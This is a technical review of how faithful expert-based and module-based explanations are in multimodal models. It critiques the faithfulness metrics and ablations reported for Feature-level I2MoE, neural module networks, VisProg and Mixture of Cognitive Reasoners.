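The original I2MoE compresses each modality into a single vector before its experts process it, so its explanations can attribute a prediction to the poster as a whole but not to the piano on it. In *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers*, Kim, Babiker and colleagues removed this compression. Every expert in their model, Feature-level I2MoE, receives one vector for each image patch and each text token. Frozen pretrained encoders produce these vectors, and only the layers after the encoders are trained. The experts' roles and the training losses are the same as in I2MoE.

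The change raised micro F1 on the IMDB films from 60.3 to 67.9 and accuracy on ENRICO's app screens from 45.4% to 51.3%. Some of this gain may come from better encoders. Kim and colleagues say the comparison used identical encoders, but they also write that the original I2MoE kept its own encoders.

To explain a prediction, they calculate a separate map of important features for each expert:

1. They combine the attention weights from all the expert's layers to estimate how strongly each patch or token could influence its output.
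2. They multiply these estimates by gradients, which measure how sensitive the model's final score for the correct class is to each attention weight.
3. They split the result into an image part and a text part.

The maps explain the score for the correct class, so they show the evidence for "music" even if the model predicted something else. This makes them less useful for explaining errors.

Kim and colleagues set the vectors of the top-ranked features to zero, masking between 5% and 30% of each modality, and measured the loss in task performance. They used IMDB, ENRICO and MMHS150K (tweets with images, labelled for hate speech). On all three, masking the top-ranked features lowered performance more than masking random ones. It also lowered the performance of Feature-level I2MoE more than that of a dense transformer with the same encoders, which they interpret as stronger faithfulness.

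The comparison with random features is sound, but the comparison between the two models is not. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, illustrate the problem with two models simple enough that the correct explanation is known:

$$f_1 = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4, \qquad f_2 = 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$$

When every feature is 1, both models output 1, and each feature contributes exactly its coefficient. Removing features one at a time, from most to least important, lowers the output of $f_1$ by a cumulative 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. For $f_2$, the drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. Both explanations are perfect, but $f_2$ gets the better score because it relies mostly on one feature.

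Subtracting the random control does not solve this problem. Removing features in random order causes an average drop of 0.625 in either model, which leaves gaps of 0.125 for $f_1$ and 0.275 for $f_2$. Feature-level I2MoE may likewise have larger drops because it depends on fewer features, whether or not its maps are more accurate. Kim and colleagues suggest that its experts concentrate importance on a small set of features.

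Edin and colleagues propose rescaling each score so that 0 is the lowest and 1 the highest that any order of removal could give for the same model and input. Both linear models then get a comprehensiveness of 1. In tests on 12 language models, rescaling changed which models appeared most faithful but mostly preserved the ranking of explanation methods within each model. *Robust Infidelity* (2023) likewise warns that masking scores may not be suitable for comparing models.

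### Scores for pairs of features

Synergy and redundancy are properties of combinations, so masking single features can't identify them. Kim and colleagues therefore also score pairs, each consisting of one feature from each modality. For synergy they use the Shapley interaction index from game theory. Let $f(S)$ be an expert's score when only the features in a set $S$ are visible. The interaction between a word $u$ and a patch $v$ is

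$$\Delta_{uv}(S) = f(S \cup \{u,v\}) - f(S \cup \{u\}) - f(S \cup \{v\}) + f(S)$$

and the index is an average of this quantity over different sets $S$. A positive value means that the pair adds more together than the word and the patch add separately.

A negative value is ambiguous, because the two features may back each other up or may conflict. Kim and colleagues therefore define a second score, the redundancy gap. Let $g_u$, $g_v$ and $g_{uv}$ be the increases in the expert's score from revealing the word, the patch and both, and let $g_{\max}$ be the larger of $g_u$ and $g_v$. With averages over $S$ written as $\mathbb{E}$,

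$$R_{uv} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0, \min(g_{uv}, g_{\max}))\big]}{1 + \mathbb{E}\big[\,|g_{uv} - g_{\max}|\,\big]}$$

The score is high when one feature provides strong evidence and adding the other changes little. The table applies both formulas to three invented pairs, each with a single set $S$.

| Pair | Word alone | Patch alone | Both | Interaction | Redundancy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
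| Synergistic | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.19 |
| Redundant | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.80 |
| Patch irrelevant | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.80 |

The last row shows that the redundancy gap gives a patch that contributes nothing the same score as a perfect backup, as long as the word paired with it is important. The score therefore can't separate redundant evidence from unique evidence. Replacing $g_{\max}$ in the numerator with the smaller of the two single gains would give the irrelevant patch a score of zero.

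There are far too many possible sets to try, so Kim and colleagues sampled four per pair and considered only features that the expert's map ranked in the top 30%. Pairs of more important features had higher interaction scores on all three datasets. But they averaged only the highest-scoring 5%, 10% or 20% of pairs in each group. With four samples per pair, some scores will be high by chance, and chance differences are probably larger for features that affect the output more, so noise could produce part of this pattern.

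Masking whole pairs of features is a better test. Kim and colleagues formed pairs from the top 10% of features and zeroed 5% of those pairs, chosen either by score or at random from the same pool. They used one trained model per dataset.

| Dataset and measure | Intact | Synergy expert: random pairs | Synergy expert: top interaction scores | Redundancy expert: random pairs | Redundancy expert: top redundancy gaps |
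|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, micro F1 | 67.9 | 57.0 | 56.0 | 61.4 | 59.3 |
| ENRICO, accuracy | 54.8 | 51.4 | 48.0 | 52.4 | 51.7 |

On IMDB, masking random pairs from the synergy expert's pool lowers performance by 10.9 points, and choosing the pairs by interaction score lowers it by only 1.0 more, so most of the drop comes from losing important features of any kind. The synergy result is stronger on ENRICO, where the extra drop is 3.4 points. For redundancy on ENRICO, the extra drop is 0.7 points, or about two app screens.

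Kim and colleagues argue that these extra losses must come from interactions, because all the pairs consist of important features. But in their results, interaction scores rise with feature importance, so the top-scoring pairs may simply contain the most important features in the pool. Random pairs matched for importance would be a better control. A test of redundancy would also need to mask each feature alone, because if two features back each other up, masking only one should cause little loss.

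### Penalising overlap between experts

Three months later, Kim and colleagues published *Does Role Specialization Matter for Explanation Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts?*, which tests whether making the experts less alike improves the explanations. All the experts in Feature-level I2MoE receive the same encoded input and train on the same task, so they may learn much the same thing. Their roles would then be little more than names, which could make the explanations unfaithful.

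Each expert $i$ turns example $n$ into an internal vector $z_i^{(n)}$ with $D$ entries. Kim and colleagues added a decorrelation loss, which penalises similarity between these vectors, and tried three versions of it. For two experts $i$ and $j$ and a batch of $B$ examples, they are:

- **Cosine:** The loss is the average squared cosine similarity between the two experts' vectors for the same example,

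$$L_{\cos} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{n=1}^{B} \cos^2\big(z_i^{(n)}, z_j^{(n)}\big)$$

- **Centred kernel alignment (CKA):** This version compares how the experts arrange the whole batch. If $\tilde{Z}_i$ contains expert $i$'s vectors as rows, after subtraction of their average, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries,

$$L_{\mathrm{CKA}} = \frac{\|\tilde{Z}_i^{\top}\tilde{Z}_j\|_F^2}{\|\tilde{Z}_i^{\top}\tilde{Z}_i\|_F\,\|\tilde{Z}_j^{\top}\tilde{Z}_j\|_F}$$

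- **Barlow:** This version penalises correlations $C_{ij}(a,c)$ between entry $a$ of one expert's vector and a different entry $c$ of the other's,

$$L_{\mathrm{Barlow}} = \frac{1}{D(D-1)}\sum_{a \neq c} C_{ij}(a,c)^2$$

CKA is 1 if the experts' arrangements differ only by a rotation or a change of scale, and 0 if no entry of one expert's vectors correlates with any entry of the other's. The Barlow loss ignores correlations between matching entries, so two identical experts would have a loss of zero if the entries within each vector were uncorrelated with one another. In practice, the loss still lowered the average CKA between experts on every dataset.

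Kim and colleagues average the decorrelation loss over all pairs of experts, multiply it by a coefficient $\lambda$ and add it to I2MoE's training objective. The loss does not specify a role for each expert, so it can make the experts differ without making them differ in the intended way.

### Larger gaps on three datasets

Kim and colleagues tested the method on ENRICO, IMDB and MIMIC-IV. For MIMIC-IV, they used laboratory values, clinical notes and diagnosis codes. This time they explained the predicted class instead of the correct one and replaced masked features with an average value instead of zero. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the AOPC gaps over random masking across three training runs.

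| Dataset and gap | No decorrelation | Cosine | CKA | Barlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENRICO, comprehensiveness | 13.2 ± 2.9 | 22.4 ± 4.6 | 29.1 ± 11.4 | 22.7 ± 8.8 |
| ENRICO, sufficiency | 8.8 ± 2.5 | 23.0 ± 5.7 | 16.2 ± 10.4 | 19.8 ± 7.5 |
| MIMIC-IV, comprehensiveness | 3.3 ± 1.4 | 5.6 ± 4.0 | 8.8 ± 3.0 | 5.3 ± 1.3 |
| MIMIC-IV, sufficiency | 3.8 ± 2.2 | 5.5 ± 3.3 | 8.4 ± 3.3 | 4.7 ± 2.1 |
| IMDB, comprehensiveness | 20.4 ± 2.6 | 27.1 ± 4.9 | 24.7 ± 1.2 | 24.8 ± 2.8 |
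| IMDB, sufficiency | 23.9 ± 2.7 | 26.2 ± 2.2 | 26.5 ± 0.8 | 26.1 ± 1.3 |

Every decorrelated version has a larger average gap than the baseline, and classification scores stay within two points of the baseline's. These results held across three kinds of data, which is the best evidence for the method.

However, three runs are few for results that vary this much. The largest improvement is 15.8 points, for comprehensiveness on ENRICO with CKA. Its standard 95% confidence interval, treating the runs as independent, extends from about −10 to 42 points. The 18 improvements are also not independent of each other, because each dataset has only one set of baseline runs and the two gaps come from the same models.

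The way Kim and colleagues chose $\lambda$ also favours decorrelation. They tried 18 values, from 0.00001 to 10, and discarded those that lowered classification scores by more than 2 points on validation data. From the rest, they picked the value with the largest comprehensiveness gap on the same data. The test data were separate, which limits the bias. But each decorrelated version was the best of up to 18 candidates on nearly the same measure that the final test used, while the baseline had only one setting. Choosing $\lambda$ by classification accuracy alone would show how much of the improvement depends on selecting for the comprehensiveness gap.

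Removing more of the overlap between experts did not consistently make explanations more faithful, which suggests that overlap is not the main cause of unfaithful explanations. On IMDB, the CKA version reduced the average CKA between experts only from 0.155 to 0.124, while the Barlow version reduced it to 0.002, yet their comprehensiveness gaps are almost equal. On MIMIC-IV, the Barlow version reduced CKA the most but improved comprehensiveness the least. Kim and colleagues accept that expert separation does not fully determine faithfulness.

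Decorrelation produces a different model, so the problem that Edin and colleagues identified arises here too. On ENRICO, the CKA version raised comprehensiveness from 19.0 to 35.2 for the features named in the explanation, but only from 5.8 to 6.2 for random features, so the model did not merely become more sensitive to all masking. But a model that had come to rely on fewer features would show the same pattern, as the two linear models do. Rescaling the scores as Edin and colleagues propose would help to show whether that happened here. This should take relatively little compute, because masking happens after the frozen encoders and only the small layers that follow them would have to run again.

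These scores also do not test whether the experts' role labels are correct, because Kim and colleagues merge the maps from all the experts into one ranking of features per modality before masking anything. Swapping the names of the synergy and redundancy experts in the trained model would not change any number in the table.

### Roles with and without decorrelation

Kim and colleagues trained models on ENRICO with and without the interaction loss, and with and without CKA decorrelation, to test whether the roles themselves contribute.

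| Model | Comprehensiveness gap | Sufficiency gap | Micro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 16.45 | 13.50 | 52.05 |
| Roles only | 13.21 | 8.76 | 52.74 |
| Decorrelation only | 17.53 | 10.01 | 52.05 |
| Both | 29.05 | 16.17 | 52.05 |

Experts trained for specific roles scored worse on both measures than experts trained without them, although the 3.24-point difference in comprehensiveness is about as large as the variation between runs. This is surprising because the design is meant to make the model interpretable. Kim and colleagues conclude that assigning roles is not enough to make explanations faithful when the experts still overlap.

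The two methods appear to work much better together. If their effects merely added up, the full model would have a comprehensiveness gap of about 14.3, not 29.05. The evidence from sufficiency is weaker, because the full model is only 2.67 points better than the model with neither method, and its runs have a standard deviation of 10.44. Decorrelation alone slightly raised the comprehensiveness gap but lowered the sufficiency gap. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) also calls the consistency between faithfulness measures questionable and notes that the best explanation by one measure can be the worst by another.

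A further experiment raises doubts about whether the roles are needed. Kim and colleagues added CKA decorrelation to an ordinary sparse mixture of experts, whose experts have no assigned roles. On ENRICO, this raised the model's comprehensiveness gap from 20.24 to 28.97 and its sufficiency gap from 19.71 to 27.01, so that it matched the role-based model on comprehensiveness and exceeded it on sufficiency. Even before decorrelation, it had larger gaps than the model with roles only. These comparisons across architectures need the same caution as any comparison between models, but they do not support the idea that roles make explanations more faithful.

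The results also differ for decorrelation without roles, which did little in the ablation but helped considerably in the sparse model. Kim and colleagues do not explain the difference. The best $\lambda$ may depend on the architecture, in which case a fair comparison would need a separate search for $\lambda$ in each row of the ablation.

### Data with known interactions

To test whether the weights identify the right expert, Kim and colleagues used synthetic data in which the label depends on one modality, on a signal copied into both, or on a combination such as exclusive or. They measured the average weight the model gave to the expert with the matching role. The model has four experts for two modalities, so equal weights would be 25% each.

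| What determines the label | Matching expert's weight, roles only | With CKA decorrelation | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First modality alone | 30.7% | 41.6% | 10 |
| Second modality alone | 22.2% | 33.0% | 10 |
| Combination of both | 16.1% | 27.0% | 3 |
| Signal present in both | 26.2% | 39.6% | 6 |

Without decorrelation, two of the four matching experts got less than an equal share of the weight. The synergy expert got 16.1% on data where all the evidence was synergistic. So the losses meant to create the roles did not reliably direct weight to the right expert, even in the simplest cases. A user who took the largest weight as the explanation would often have misidentified the kind of interaction.

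Decorrelation raised the matching expert's weight above an equal share of 25% in all four cases, which is the most direct evidence that it helps experts fit their assigned roles. The effect is moderate, since between 58% and 73% of the weight still went to experts with the wrong role. For synergy, the matching expert's weight was two percentage points above an equal share. The table gives averages without their spread, so it is unclear how stable that margin is.

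The values of $\lambda$ in the synthetic test also limit what it implies for real data, because they are at least 15 times as large as any value chosen for CKA on ENRICO, MIMIC-IV or IMDB, where $\lambda$ was between 0.0001 and 0.2. The improvement in role alignment therefore comes from much stronger decorrelation than the improvement in faithfulness. Testing $\lambda = 0.2$ on the synthetic data would show whether the two improvements occur together.

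Weights alone don't show how much an expert contributes, so removing each expert in turn on the synthetic data would test the experts' roles more directly. If the synergy expert captures synergy, removing it should lower accuracy on exclusive-or labels but not on labels that depend on one modality.

### Inputs the model never saw in training

All the masking tests remove parts of the input, which makes it unlike the training data, so a drop in the score may reflect the unfamiliar input instead of the loss of evidence. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives an example. Suppose a model learns to classify the sentiment of single words, and a test replaces the word with a special mask symbol. The model was never trained on that symbol, so its response depends largely on its random starting weights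 and other training settings. Two models trained on the same data could then get different faithfulness scores for reasons unrelated to their explanations. This may contribute to the wide spread between runs on ENRICO.

I2MoE's training only partly prepares the model for these tests, because it replaces whole modalities with random numbers, whereas the tests replace a few patches or words with zeros or averages. Hase and colleagues recommend adding a randomly masked copy of every example during training. In their text classifiers, this lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets and made the models much more robust to masking. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) combines similar training with a statistical check on whether masked inputs still resemble the training data, though this check can detect a mismatch but cannot rule one out.

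Models can also get high scores without better explanations. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, built a wrapper around a text classifier that detects masked inputs and changes the classifier's confidence only for those. On film reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based explanations from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the predictions or explanations for intact reviews. With the wrapper, even randomly highlighted words scored 0.65, compared with 0.38 for the best method without it. Choosing the decorrelation strength with the largest comprehensiveness gap can similarly favour a model whose response to masking happens to raise the score, even though decorrelation does not deliberately target masked inputs.

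The frozen encoders also limit the tests, because their attention layers have already mixed information between positions. Zeroing the vector for "piano" therefore leaves traces of the piano in the vectors for neighbouring words. The tests show which encoded vectors the experts depend on, but these may not match the words and image regions highlighted for the reader. The tests also do not explain the encoders, which do much of the processing needed to recognise a piano. The trained parts are small classifiers that choose among fixed labels, so the results may not carry over to models such as Qwen3-VL, which write their answers word by word and whose experts have no assigned roles.

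## Modules built for named reasoning steps

A module that outputs a number or a marked region of the picture is easier to check than an expert in an MoE layer, because anyone can compare its output with the picture. Since 2015, researchers have built models from such modules, naming each one after a reasoning step. A module may not perform the step it is named after, and researchers have measured this directly for some of these models.

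### From a question to a layout

*Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2015) describes a method that builds a different network for each question from small, reusable modules. Most of these modules exchange heatmaps with high values at the relevant places in the picture.

| Module | Receives | Produces | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| attend | image | heatmap | attend[dog] marks the dogs |
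| re-attend | heatmap | heatmap | re-attend[above] moves the marked region up |
| combine | two heatmaps | heatmap | combine[and] keeps what both have marked |
| classify | image and heatmap | label | classify[color] names the colour of the marked region |
| measure | heatmap | label | measure[is] reports whether anything is marked |

The question's grammar determines the layout. A parser finds how the words depend on each other, and a fixed procedure reduces "What color is the truck?" to color(truck). The innermost words become attend modules. Words in between become re-attend modules if they have one input and combine modules if they have two. The outermost word becomes a measure module in a yes-or-no question and a classify module in any other.

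"Is there a red shape above a circle?" gives a layout of five modules:

`measure[is](combine[and](attend[red], re-attend[above](attend[circle])))`

Suppose the picture is a three-by-three grid with a red square in the top middle cell, a blue circle in the centre and a red triangle at the bottom left. If every module does what its name suggests, the network runs as follows:

1. attend[red] marks the top middle and bottom left cells.
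2. attend[circle] marks the centre.
3. re-attend[above] moves that mark up to the top middle cell.
4. combine[and] keeps the top middle cell, the only one in both heatmaps.
5. measure[is] receives a heatmap that is not empty and answers "yes".

If the network had wrongly answered "no" because it missed the circle, the second heatmap would show the mistake.

Training does not require each module to perform the step it is named for. Andreas and colleagues trained all the modules together on pictures, questions and answers, and expected them to specialise as a result. The module attend[red] is the set of weights that the network uses whenever "red" is an innermost word. Those weights could help by finding red things, but training would also reward any other behaviour that leads to right answers.

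The full model combines the module network's output with the predictions of a recurrent network that reads only the question. Andreas and colleagues added the recurrent network partly because the parser discards grammar, so that "What is flying?" and "What are flying?" get the same layout, and partly to allow sensible guesses, such as "brown" for the colour of a bear. The heatmaps do not explain an answer when such a guess determines it.

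### Comparing outputs with names

Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, measured how well the modules' outputs match their names. They used NLVR2, a dataset in which a model judges whether a sentence about two photographs is true. An object detector proposes boxes, and modules such as find and filter give each box a probability of belonging to their output. For "All the dogs are black", the program is

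`equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))`

If the photographs show two dogs and only one is black, `find` should select two boxes and `filter` should keep one. The counts then differ, so the sentence is false. Subramanian and colleagues supplied the correct program for every sentence, so parsing errors could not affect the result.

For 536 examples, experts drew the boxes that each module should have selected. A box counted as selected if its probability was above 0.5. A selected box was correct if the area it shared with an expert's box was more than half of the area the two covered together. If the experts marked three dogs and the find module selected four boxes, two of which each matched a different dog, precision would be 2/4, recall 2/3 and F1, which combines them, 0.57.

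| Version | Accuracy (%) | F1, all modules | find | filter | relocate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible count module | 71.2 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Count by adding probabilities | 68.4 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Small count module | 69.6 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Small count module, isolated words | 67.3 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Small count module, supervised outputs | 69.6 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
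| Small count module, both changes | 68.7 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Best possible with these boxes | | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.75 |

The first version was almost as accurate as LXMERT, the undivided model it builds on, which scored 71.7%. Yet its modules' outputs had an F1 of 0.11. Average precision and recall were both 0.39, so the low F1 means the two were rarely high on the same example. A module that selects nearly every box, for instance, has high recall but low precision. In one case, the find module gave meaningless probabilities to most boxes, but the count module still returned the correct number, three.

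This was possible because the flexible count module receives the visual features of the boxes as well as their probabilities, so it can learn to detect the dogs itself. The find module then gets little useful feedback from training. The simplest replacement adds up the probabilities and has no parameters, so training can correct a wrong count only by changing what find and filter select. But it counts overlapping boxes twice, and twenty boxes with a probability of 5% each add up to one dog. The small count module has fewer than 300 parameters and learns to ignore overlapping and unlikely boxes. Like the simple sum, it doesn't receive the visual features.

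The other two changes concern find and filter. In "red car", LXMERT's vector for "car" may already encode that the car is red. If so, find[car] can select only the red cars, leaving filter[red] nothing to do. Subramanian and colleagues therefore hid the words a module was not supposed to use. Before this change, find[llamas] selected none of the llamas in one picture, apparently because the sentence was about llamas eating and the ones pictured were not. To supervise the modules' outputs, they also first trained find and filter on questions from another dataset, GQA, for which annotations show which boxes are right.

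They also tested module networks on DROP, a set of questions about text passages. Their measure penalizes giving low probability to the right words, so lower is better. Supervising some module outputs reduced the penalty from 11.2 to 6.5, and the answer score rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7. In a version that learned its programs without examples, removing a module that could take the answer directly from the passage reduced the penalty from 9.5 to 6.9, but the answer score fell from 63.5 to 60.8. The removed module had helped with questions that the named modules could not express.

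In the best version, the find module had an F1 of 0.71 on dogs and 0.05 on safety pins. A low F1 can have two causes. The module may be bad at recognising safety pins, in which case its boxes would still correctly show why a count was wrong. If it did another module's work instead, the boxes would mislead the reader even when the answer was right. Replacing a module's output with the experts' boxes and checking whether the answer changes accordingly would help to separate these cases.

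### New combinations of familiar steps

If modules really perform separate steps, a network should handle new combinations of those steps. Subramanian and colleagues found no such benefit on NLVR2, where their least faithful version tended to generalise best to longer or differently built programs. On DROP, they trained a network on questions about maximums and tested it on questions about minimums, and did the same with "greater than" and "less than". Supervising the modules' outputs raised the score from 32.3 to 78.3. However, the supervision also gave the network extra information about which numbers and dates matter, so the gain may not be due to faithfulness itself.

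Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic Generalization*, studied the effect of the layout in a much simpler setting. Each picture contains five scattered letters and digits, and each question takes the form "Is there an A left of a B?" With 36 characters and four relations, there are 5,040 possible questions. In the hardest version, the training questions paired each left-hand character with only one right-hand character, so the model learned from 144 questions and had to answer the other 4,896.

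Every module network in the study consisted of three modules of the same kind. In the tree layout, two modules each receive the picture and one character's name, and the third combines their outputs according to the relation. In the chain layout, each module passes its output to the next. The tree was almost perfect on the hardest version, while the chain did barely better than chance. The chain performed well when all the questions appeared in training. Two general-purpose networks, MAC and FiLM, had error rates of 13.7% and 34.7% on the hardest version.

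Bahdanau and colleagues chose the tree layout themselves, which takes knowledge of the task. *Learning to Reason* (Hu, Andreas and colleagues, 2017) had shown that a network can learn to predict layouts without a parser. On CLEVR, a set of compositional questions about computer-generated scenes, this method cut errors by nearly half compared with the best attention-based models. Bahdanau and colleagues also tried learning the layout on their own questions, by letting training choose between the tree and the chain.

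The result depended heavily on the tree's starting probability. At 90%, the error rate on the hardest version stayed below 0.5%. At 10%, the network kept the chain and had an error rate between 32% and 48%, depending on the type of module. With one type of module, the probability started at 50% and ended at 56% on average. The error rate was only 1.6%, but the answers came from a mixture of both layouts, so there was no single layout to show a reader.

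They also fixed the tree and let each module learn which words of the question to use. The error rate on the hardest version was 27.2%, and it fell to 0.2% with 18 training partners for each character. In typical successful runs, however, the two modules meant to locate characters still gave much of their weight to the relation word, so the model could generalise to new pairs without each module keeping strictly to its intended step. Even the fixed tree's success is only indirect evidence that its modules locate characters, because they pass on feature maps instead of readable heatmaps.

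### Programs that call vision models

Large language models made it possible to write the layout as ordinary code. Gupta and Kembhavi (2022), in *Visual Programming*, introduced VisProg, in which GPT-3 sees a few example instructions with matching programs and then writes a program for a new instruction. The program calls existing vision models, which need no further training. For "Are there both ties and glasses in the picture?", Gupta and Kembhavi show a program with these steps:

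1. Loc finds boxes around ties.
2. Count counts those boxes.
3. Loc finds boxes around glasses.
4. Count counts those boxes.
5. Eval returns "yes" if both counts are above zero, and "no" otherwise.

In the worked example in the Allen Institute for AI's *Visual Programming*, the counts are 1 and 0, so the answer is "no". VisProg arranges the boxes and counts into a visual record of the steps. ViperGPT, a similar system from a few months later, gives the language model a library of vision functions and runs the program it writes on images or video, as *Don't Show Pixels, Show Cues* (2026) describes. According to the Georgia Tech course slides *L18 ViperGPT*, this program is unrestricted Python, while VisProg writes a list of instructions for a separate interpreter to run.

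A visual program reveals more about how an answer was computed than the layout of a neural module network does. The Count step is a line of code rather than a trained network, so it does count boxes. There is no joint training that could cause Loc to perform another step's task. The final answer is a known function of the intermediate values, so anyone can recalculate it by hand.

The program does not show what happens inside a call to a vision model. Loc, for example, returns boxes without the reasons for selecting them. In some programs, most of the reasoning happens inside such calls. To check whether two pictures contain six people in total, VisProg runs a question-answering model on each picture with the question "How many people are in the image?", so that model does all the finding and counting. Gupta and Kembhavi later replaced this model, ViLT, with a more accurate one, BLIP, so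 the same line of code can run quite different computations.

Most remaining errors seem to arise inside these calls. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) reports a manual check of 100 random VisProg examples from each of three datasets. The vision models caused most of the errors, and very few programs were wrong. In one example, the question was whether a picture contained a laptop or a chair made of plastic. The program found both objects and ran the question-answering model on each, but the model gave "no" a probability of 0.69 for the laptop when the correct answer was "yes". An engineer can use the program to see which call failed, but not why the model got the material wrong.

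Checking only the wrong answers can't show whether the program reached its correct answers through correct steps. If the chair in that picture had been plastic, the program would have answered "yes" correctly despite the mistake about the laptop. Likewise, once VisProg has counted no glasses, a mistake in counting ties can't change its answer of "no". Scoring the intermediate values on correctly answered questions, as Subramanian and colleagues did with boxes, would show how often this happens.

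Code is easier to check than prose, and later work makes use of this. *Benchmarking Multimodal CoT Reward Model Stepwise by Visual Program* (2025) treats the execution of a program and its intermediate variables as a chain of reasoning steps, so judging a step means judging code. *VisualCoding* (2026) describes a system that writes a program for a family of questions, revises it after trial runs and then freezes it. The system also learns a rule for which inputs the program can handle, and uses the program's answer directly only if the output is valid and the rule accepts the input.

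Freezing the program makes it easier to interpret, because a person can study one program carefully instead of a new one for each question. The program never receives the reference answers, so it cannot copy them. But those answers guide both the search for the program and the scoring, so a program could still pass by reaching the right answers through a wrong intermediate value.

### Experts for language, logic, social and world knowledge

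Researchers have also brought back modules with named jobs in transformers with routers. *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues, 2025) divides each layer of text-only language models into four experts modelled on brain networks. The language expert is for processing words, the logic expert for demanding problems such as mathematics, the social expert for other people's beliefs and feelings, and the world expert for general knowledge and longer events. Each expert is a copy of a transformer block with its own attention, and the router sends each token to one expert per layer.

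The training has three stages:

1. AlKhamissi and colleagues collected 3,055 worked answers to problems in logic, social reasoning and world knowledge. GPT-4o assigned each phrase to one of the four experts, and only that expert processed the phrase during training. The router played no part.
2. They froze the experts and trained the router on the same examples.
3. They trained the whole model on 939,000 general instructions and left the router free to choose.

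The experts kept their roles through the last stage, although nothing enforced them any longer. Early layers still sent most tokens to the language expert, while later layers sent mathematics mainly to the logic expert and descriptions of feelings to the social expert. In a comparison with independent human ratings of 1,000 short sentences, the router gave the social expert more probability the more strongly people judged a sentence to be about mental states.

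Removing experts had the effects their names suggest, at least for mathematics. According to the project page for *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (2026), performance on two mathematics benchmarks dropped sharply without the logic expert and improved slightly without the social expert. In a model built from Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 34.7% to 39.0% without the social expert. This gain means that the router had been sending some tokens from mathematics problems to the social expert, which lowered accuracy. By contrast, removing the vision-exclusive experts from Qwen3-VL did little harm to its performance on tasks involving images.

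The evidence for the other roles is weaker. Removing the language expert lowered scores on most tasks, but so would removing any expert that processes nearly all tokens in the early layers. On two broad benchmarks, some groups of questions depended on several experts at once. AlKhamissi and colleagues also borrowed tests that neuroscientists use to locate brain networks. These tests identified the language and logic experts, but on an earlier version of the project page, the team reports that the test for social reasoning did not identify the social expert and suspects that the test's dataset was too small.

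Dividing a model into experts with set roles sometimes lowered its scores. With Llama-3.2-3B, an undivided model trained on comparable data scored higher on all four reasoning benchmarks, by 0.8 points on GSM8K and 3.2 on MMLU's exam questions. The design with set roles did better than four experts with random assignments on three of the four benchmarks.

A second version copied only the feed-forward networks, as most mixture-of-experts models do. It developed the intended roles with Llama-3.2-1B but not with the 3B model or another model with 1.7 billion parameters. The same data and training stages were therefore not enough to produce these roles in the larger models with this common design, which Qwen3-VL also uses.

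*Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) extends the idea to six domains, including spatial and numerical processing, and compares each expert with one brain region. A match between an expert and its region wouldn't show that the model's answers depend on that expert. Clear divisions between experts may be rarer in models that aren't trained for named roles. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) tested Command A+, a language model with 128 experts, in a preregistered study and reports that the model's apparent modularity "mostly dissolves".

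### What holds a module to its job

Training on final answers rewards a module for anything that improves those answers, including doing another module's work. *On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (2024) cites earlier findings that modules become coupled and fail to specialise usefully unless strong constraints keep them apart. In I2MoE, the only constraint meant to keep the interaction experts apart is their interaction loss.

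Restricting a module's inputs can prevent it from taking over another module's step. For example, a count module that never receives visual features can't detect dogs itself. But modules trained together could still learn to pass extra information through their outputs. The find module could give black dogs a probability of 0.99 and other dogs 0.51. The test by Subramanian and colleagues would count every dog as found, because both values are above 0.5, but a large count module could learn to use the difference to pick out the black dogs, which is the filter module's job.

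A module that only adds up probabilities has too little capacity to decode anything from its inputs. Subramanian and colleagues changed the count module's inputs and size at the same time, so their results don't show which change mattered more. Testing a large count module without visual features would separate the two effects.

Supervised outputs specify what a module should do, rather than only limiting what it can do. In the NLVR2 experiments, adding them to the small count module raised F1 from 0.28 to 0.36 with no loss of accuracy, whereas hiding words lowered accuracy by 2.3 points. But supervision needs labels for each step, and there were none for relocate, the module that moves from an object to a related one, such as from a dog to its tongue. Its F1 was no better in the final version than in the first.

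Staged training first trains a module for its role, then relies on later training to preserve that role. Subramanian and colleagues also supervised find and filter only before the main training, and the benefit lasted. AlKhamissi and colleagues obtained lasting roles from far fewer examples than the later training used, but the method can fail, as it did in the larger feed-forward versions.

VisProg avoids the problem by not training its modules together. However, its vision models don't adapt to the task, and they cause most of its errors. A developer could train them further on the final answers, but this would reward Loc for any boxes that lead to the right answer, even if they don't contain a tie.

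## How people judge expert-based explanations

Anyone can check VisProg's count of ties by looking at the picture, but a film poster doesn't show whether a weight of 0.3 for synergy is right. Some researchers have instead asked people whether explanations based on such weights make sense to them.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

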